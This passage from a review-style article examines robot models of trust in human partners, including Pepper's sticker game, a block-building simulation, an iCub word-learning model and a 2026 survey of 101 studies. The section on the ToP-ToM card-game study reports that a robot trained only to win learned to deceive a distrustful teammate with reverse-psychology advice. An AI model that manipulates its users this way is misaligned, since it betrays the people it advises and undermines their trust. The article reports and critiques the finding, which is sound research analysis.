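The simulations lack a comparison with a robot that distrusts every partner and so always supervises. Supervision almost always leads to a valid line, as the scores of the worst partners show, so such a robot should succeed nearly every time with all seven partners. In the table, the robot with the trust model averages 0.81 and the robot without it 0.47. The scores of the two 80% partners are consistent with this, since the one the robot distrusted at first did slightly better (0.81 against 0.80).

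The robot would do best on the study's measure if it trusted nobody, because the gain comes from correcting mistakes and trust only limits how often the robot corrects them. Limiting supervision may still be useful, but to show this, the researchers would have to lower the robot's score for the time and goodwill that supervision uses up, then test whether the trust model outperforms constant supervision.

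This weakness is common in the field. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, reviewed 101 studies and found that the vast majority compared a robot's performance with and without trust, under conditions of the researchers' own devising. They call for shared baselines. They also warn that performance tends to fall when a model moves from simulation to a physical robot, which is a particular concern here because no person has tested the combined system. (One passage of the review describes the 2021 study as an experiment with Pepper, but its table correctly lists it as a simulation.)

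Real partners would also react to the robot. It explains its corrections, so someone who had misunderstood the rule might learn it after a game or two, while someone else might stop trying because the robot corrects every mistake. The simulated partners could do neither because their success rates were fixed in advance.

The system doesn't distinguish a partner who can't build a valid line from one who chooses not to. Vinanzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and it makes no difference to getting the blocks in order. But ignoring the distinction gives up much of the reason for including theory of mind. Explaining the rule once would be enough for a partner who doesn't know it, but would achieve nothing with one who is breaking it on purpose.

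## Later work, reception and the authors' public views

In 2026, Vinanzi and Cangelosi published a review of robot models of trust with Marta Romeo and Francesco Semeraro in *The International Journal of Robotics Research*. The same four had given preliminary results in a workshop paper, *Computational Trust in Robotics* (Semeraro, Romeo and colleagues, 2024). They define computational trust as any mathematical model that a robot uses to judge trust. They call it artificial trust when the robot decides whether to trust someone else, as Pepper does, and natural trust when the robot estimates how far someone trusts it.

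### A survey of 101 models

Vinanzi and colleagues searched three databases for papers from 2013 to 2023 on trust between humans and robots or other artificial agents. The search returned 1,916 papers, or 1,429 after removing duplicates, earlier reviews and early-access papers. The four authors cut these to 438 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 101 after a closer examination. Each paper had to present a quantitative model of trust and test it in an experiment. This rule excluded papers that criticised a model without building another, so the review can't show what objections the robot models have met.

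| How the review classifies the studies | Number |
|---|---|
| **Direction of trust** | |
| Robot judges another agent | 40 |
| Robot estimates another agent's trust in it | 51 |
| Both | 10 |
| **Type of model** | |
| Deterministic (the same inputs always give the same trust value) | 54 |
| Probabilistic | 28 |
| Machine learning | 8 |
| Game theory | 2 |
| More than one type | 9 |
| **Test** | |
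| Computer simulation | 55 |
| Physical robot or other real-world setting | 30 |
| Online or on-screen study with people | 8 |
| More than one setting | 8 |

The review classes both the 2019 and 2021 models as probabilistic, and lists the first as a real-world test on a humanoid and the second as a simulation with a robotic arm. Only five of the 101 studies have a humanoid robot as the trustor, and this research group wrote two of them, so the Pepper demonstration is unusual in running this kind of model on a humanoid that meets people. But like most of the real-world tests, it took place in a laboratory, and Vinanzi and colleagues want researchers to try their models in less orderly places.

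According to the workshop paper, there are few models of a robot's trust in its user. In the full review, however, 40 of the 101 studies model a robot's trust in people, alone or alongside other kinds of trust. The subject may be neglected in research on trust and robots as a whole, where most studies measure people's attitudes, but it isn't neglected among mathematical models.

Seventeen of those 40 studies base the robot's trust on how well the person performs the task. The review does not list the 2021 model among them, although the robot in that study judges a partner entirely by her good and bad games. Scoring people on their record is therefore common in the field, and theory of mind distinguishes the group's models more by how they describe a person than by what they measure.

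The review reports that the number of papers per year rose from three in 2013 to 19 in 2023. It attributes the growth to recent articles on the two-way nature of trust, citing the 2021 paper as one of two examples. That may be partly right, but yearly totals can't show what caused the rise, and most of the papers in the sample came out before 2021.

### Learning words from people who get them wrong

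Patacchiola and Cangelosi's next model dealt with vocabulary instead of stickers. In *A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind* (*IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*, 2022), they argue that artificial systems need to tell informants apart and learn from the reliable ones. Patacchiola had described what appears to be an earlier version of the model in his thesis.

In the thesis, a caregiver teaches the iCub robot the names of common objects, such as a ball, a cup and a dog. Two informants then name these objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. The caregiver asks the robot which informant was bad at answering. Finally, both informants suggest a name for an object the robot has never seen, and the caregiver asks the robot what the object is called.

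Pepper uses its Bayesian network to choose where to search, while the iCub uses its network to generate the feedback it learns from. Nobody tells the iCub whether its name for the new object is right, so the network computes an internal cost from the informant's reputation, whether the robot agrees with her and how confident the robot is. One part of the program, the actor, proposes a name, and another, the critic, learns to predict the cost. The difference between the predicted and actual cost then strengthens or weakens the links between what the robot sees and the words it knows. Patacchiola modelled this loop on the brain's dopamine system.

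Three- and four-year-olds both picked out the unreliable informant more often than chance, but only the four-year-olds used this knowledge and preferred the reliable informant's name for the new object. The robot performed similarly to the children in both age groups.

This is an advance on the sticker model. Neither of Pepper's settings can represent a child who, like many of Vanderbilt's four-year-olds, recognises a liar and still follows her advice. The iCub stores an informant's reputation separately from the associations it learns, so it can record that someone is unreliable and still follow their advice. The age at which children stop following an informant they recognise as unreliable differs between the two experiments, perhaps because one informant was only wrong about names while the other was deceiving them. However, the children's results were available before the robot's, and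 Patacchiola leaves to future work the question of whether the model can predict new results.

### When the robot is the one to be trusted

Cangelosi's group has also studied people's trust in robots. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a person and a robot who team up against an opponent in a simplified version of the card game Cheat. The opponent discards cards and may lie about what they are. The robot knows whether the opponent has lied, but its teammate doesn't know that it knows. It advises her to challenge the claim or let it pass.

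The simulated teammate's trust, *T*, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much of the robot's advice has turned out well. It changes only after she challenges the opponent. Her decision also depends on a risk coefficient, *r*, calculated from the cards. Yu and colleagues give her choices as a pair of longer expressions, which simplify to

P(she challenges, if advised to) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r* − *T*))

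P(she challenges, if advised not to) = 1 / (1 + e^(*T* + *r* − 1)).

Whenever her trust *T* is below 0.5, she is more likely to challenge if the robot advises against it than if the robot recommends it. If her trust is 0.2 and the risk coefficient is 0.5, for example, she challenges 57% of the time when the robot advises against it and 43% of the time when the robot recommends it. To get her to challenge a liar, the robot should therefore advise her not to. When she challenges anyway and exposes him, she learns that the advice was bad. Her trust falls further, which makes the same trick work better in the next round.

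Yu and colleagues trained one version of the robot only to improve the team's position in the game, and it learned to use this reverse psychology. They then added a term to the robot's reward:

*μ* × ⌈0.5 − *T*⌉ × *T*.

Here *μ* is a positive weight, *T* is now the robot's estimate of her trust, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The term rewards trust when *T* is below 0.5 and is zero when *T* is higher. The paper's explanation has this reversed, but the formula makes more sense because deception is useful only when trust is low. They report that the new version balances the team's performance against keeping her trust.

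The deception follows from how Yu and colleagues designed the teammate. In their equations, a teammate who distrusts the robot tends to do the opposite of what it recommends, and the robot learned this in training. They also mention another model from the literature, in which distrustful people ignore the robot. Reverse psychology would not work on such people, so it would take experiments with real players to establish how serious the danger is.

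Pepper has the same weakness as this simulated teammate, because it does the opposite of what a known tricker advises. A tricker who realised this could keep misleading it by pointing to the sticker, until she had given it more good advice than bad.

A 2025 study, *A Theory of Mind Motivational Framework for Social Interaction with Autonomous Cognitive Robots*, examined robots interacting with each other instead of with people. According to *Trusting me, trusting you* (2026), a University of Manchester article about its robotics research, the researchers gave pairs of robots different personalities, some more sociable and some more playful. Each robot had needs that its partner couldn't see. It used its own experience to guess what its partner's behaviour meant, and its guesses improved as they interacted.

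The pairs cooperated best when at least one robot was willing to put its partner's needs first. Inferring those needs was not enough. This result is useful for anyone designing a helpful robot, because the phrase "theory of mind" tends to blur the difference between understanding others and being willing to help them, and a tricker also benefits from knowing what her victim believes. The university's article gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the difference in cooperation was.

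### How other researchers have used the work

The review contains some indirect evidence of how the field has received the Pepper and block-building models. By its count, researchers compared their model with someone else's framework in only two of the 101 studies. Those two date from 2015 and 2017, before Cangelosi and Vinanzi's 2019 and 2021 models. This suggests that researchers had not begun to test rival models against Cangelosi and Vinanzi's by the end of 2023. They hardly tested anyone's models against each other, so this isn't a sign of particular neglect.

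More often, people cite the models as examples of what such robots can do, sometimes overstating the findings. Semeraro and colleagues, citing the group's own 2019 and 2021 papers, write that research has shown that robots able to anticipate a partner's mistakes or deceptions can raise the success rate of joint tasks. The 2019 paper didn't measure success in a joint task, and the 2021 paper used simulated partners. In its article for the public, the University of Manchester says that knowing how far to rely on a human partner helps a robot anticipate where the person might go wrong, and refers readers to the workshop paper. A general reader couldn't tell that no person took part in the main experiment behind the claim.

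Thusha Rajendran, a psychologist at Heriot-Watt University, also gave a generous account of the work in Riley's *The Psychology of Trust*, a podcast episode recorded in May 2022. He said that Cangelosi had found contexts in which a machine should not trust a human, especially a deceiver. More accurately, Cangelosi and his colleagues started from this idea and built a robot that acts on it. Rajendran worked with Cangelosi on a research project on trust, so his praise is not independent.

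In a 2022 model by Ali and colleagues, which the review includes, the robot compares a person's capabilities with what each task requires, so it can trust someone with one job and not another. Vinanzi and colleagues want robots to have the same flexibility. In their example, a robot is helping someone lay a table. If the person keeps dropping the dishes, the robot should offer to carry them and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery. The 2021 robot couldn't do this because it kept a single assessment of each partner.

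Game theory offers a more fundamental alternative because it makes trust depend on what the trustor stands to lose. It represents a situation as a table of payoffs for each combination of choices. In 2018, Alan Wagner and colleagues used such tables to describe which situations call for trust. They tested their framework against people's judgments of twelve written scenarios, and in a maze game and an investment game. The review classes the framework as a model of natural trust, so it does not compete directly with Pepper's network, but the same reasoning applies when the robot is the trustor.

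If a robot gains 1 by relying on a person who turns out to be right, loses 4 if she is wrong, and gets 0 by doing the job alone, it should rely on her only when she has more than an 80% chance of being right. Pepper's network doesn't include payoffs and chooses the more probable place. This makes no difference in the sticker game, where a wrong guess is equally bad on either side and the robot has to search somewhere. It would matter a great deal in robot-assisted surgery, the example in the 2019 paper. Pepper's probability of following even a perfect helper never exceeds 75%. If a designer used that figure as the chance that she is right, the robot would never rely on her in this example, however often she had been right before.

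The review adopts Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as accepting vulnerability, so it is odd that Pepper has nothing to lose. Rajendran made a similar point about experiments on people's trust in robots when he told Riley that "there's got to be some jeopardy". Vinanzi and colleagues say it is surprising that the field makes so little use of game theory, and suggest that researchers revisit game theory.

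### What Cangelosi and Vinanzi say in public

On the same podcast episode, the host, Sean Riley, asked Cangelosi whether a machine could learn theory of mind given enough data, which Rajendran had doubted. Cangelosi answered "yes but not the right way". He thought that a system could find regularities in data related to trust and theory of mind, but that a robot would need more than statistics to really understand other minds. He would build in the abilities that people use, starting with reading intentions from gaze and behaviour, and let the robot gradually form a picture of someone's preferences and desires.

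The sticker model illustrates both sides of this argument. It can learn about a new person from six games because its designers supplied the variables and the arrows between them. A system that had to learn this structure would need far more examples. But the robot can't add a variable that its designers left out, such as one for what an informant has seen, however many games it plays.

Cangelosi extended the argument to language. He wants robots to learn as children do, from single words to words with gestures and then to short sentences, and to connect each word with what they see and do. In 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, he acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that a robot could start small and reach the conversational range of a voice assistant such as Alexa. Systems trained on huge amounts of text have since gone far beyond the Alexa of that time in conversation. The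 2026 review recommends language models for judging trust in dialogue, but warns researchers not to treat them as complete minds, on the grounds that they lack grounded representations of belief, intention and emotion.

He also told Riley that engineers should not aim for perfect robots. People may be more sympathetic towards a robot that makes mistakes and recovers from them, he said, because they can then understand its behaviour. He was responding to Pepita Barnard, a researcher at the University of Nottingham, who had described a laundry-sorting experiment in which an actor in mirrored glasses played a robot. People tended to prefer a robot that made errors but could correct them when told how, though Barnard's team was still analysing the data.

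Cangelosi also gives a less reassuring example, an experiment in which his group had a robot sell objects to people and then change the price, sometimes to a higher one. People accepted the change more readily if the robot looked at their faces and at the object than if it stared into space or moved its eyes at random. The University of Manchester's article, by Ben Harwood and Enna Bartlett, doesn't quote Cangelosi but reports a similar effect of voice. People showed more confidence in a robot with a humanlike voice, even though they said afterwards that they preferred a robotic one.

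Eye contact and a pleasant voice do not make a robot's price offer fair or its advice correct, so engineers who make robots more trusted are not necessarily making them more trustworthy. Pepper judges people only by their record, which in this respect is a better policy than the one people seem to follow with robots.

Vinanzi now works at Sheffield Hallam University, and Oxford University Press published his book *In Robots We Trust* in September 2025. According to Sheffield Hallam University's *In Robots We Trust* (2025), the book is for general readers and is mainly about why people do or don't trust robots, including how their social and religious backgrounds influence them. The book also discusses whether robots should decide if they trust their human partners, and whether they should have the right to question commands. In a February 2026 podcast interview, Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode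 144* (2026), Vinanzi discussed how robots can tell whom to trust.

In the review, Vinanzi and colleagues discuss the ethical questions in more detail, asking whether a robot that distrusts someone should refuse an instruction or only advise against it. Their hardest example is a self-driving car that detects signs that its driver is impaired. Taking away manual control might save lives but would override the driver's freedom. They don't take a side, but they say that people should know when a robot is assessing them, and that designers should make its judgments explainable and give people a way to contest them.

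Pepper's first impressions of strangers would be hard to defend by that standard, because the robot can start out distrusting someone who has done nothing wrong, based on what other people did. A designer could avoid this by giving every stranger the same neutral record, but the robot would then lose any protection it had gained from bad experiences.
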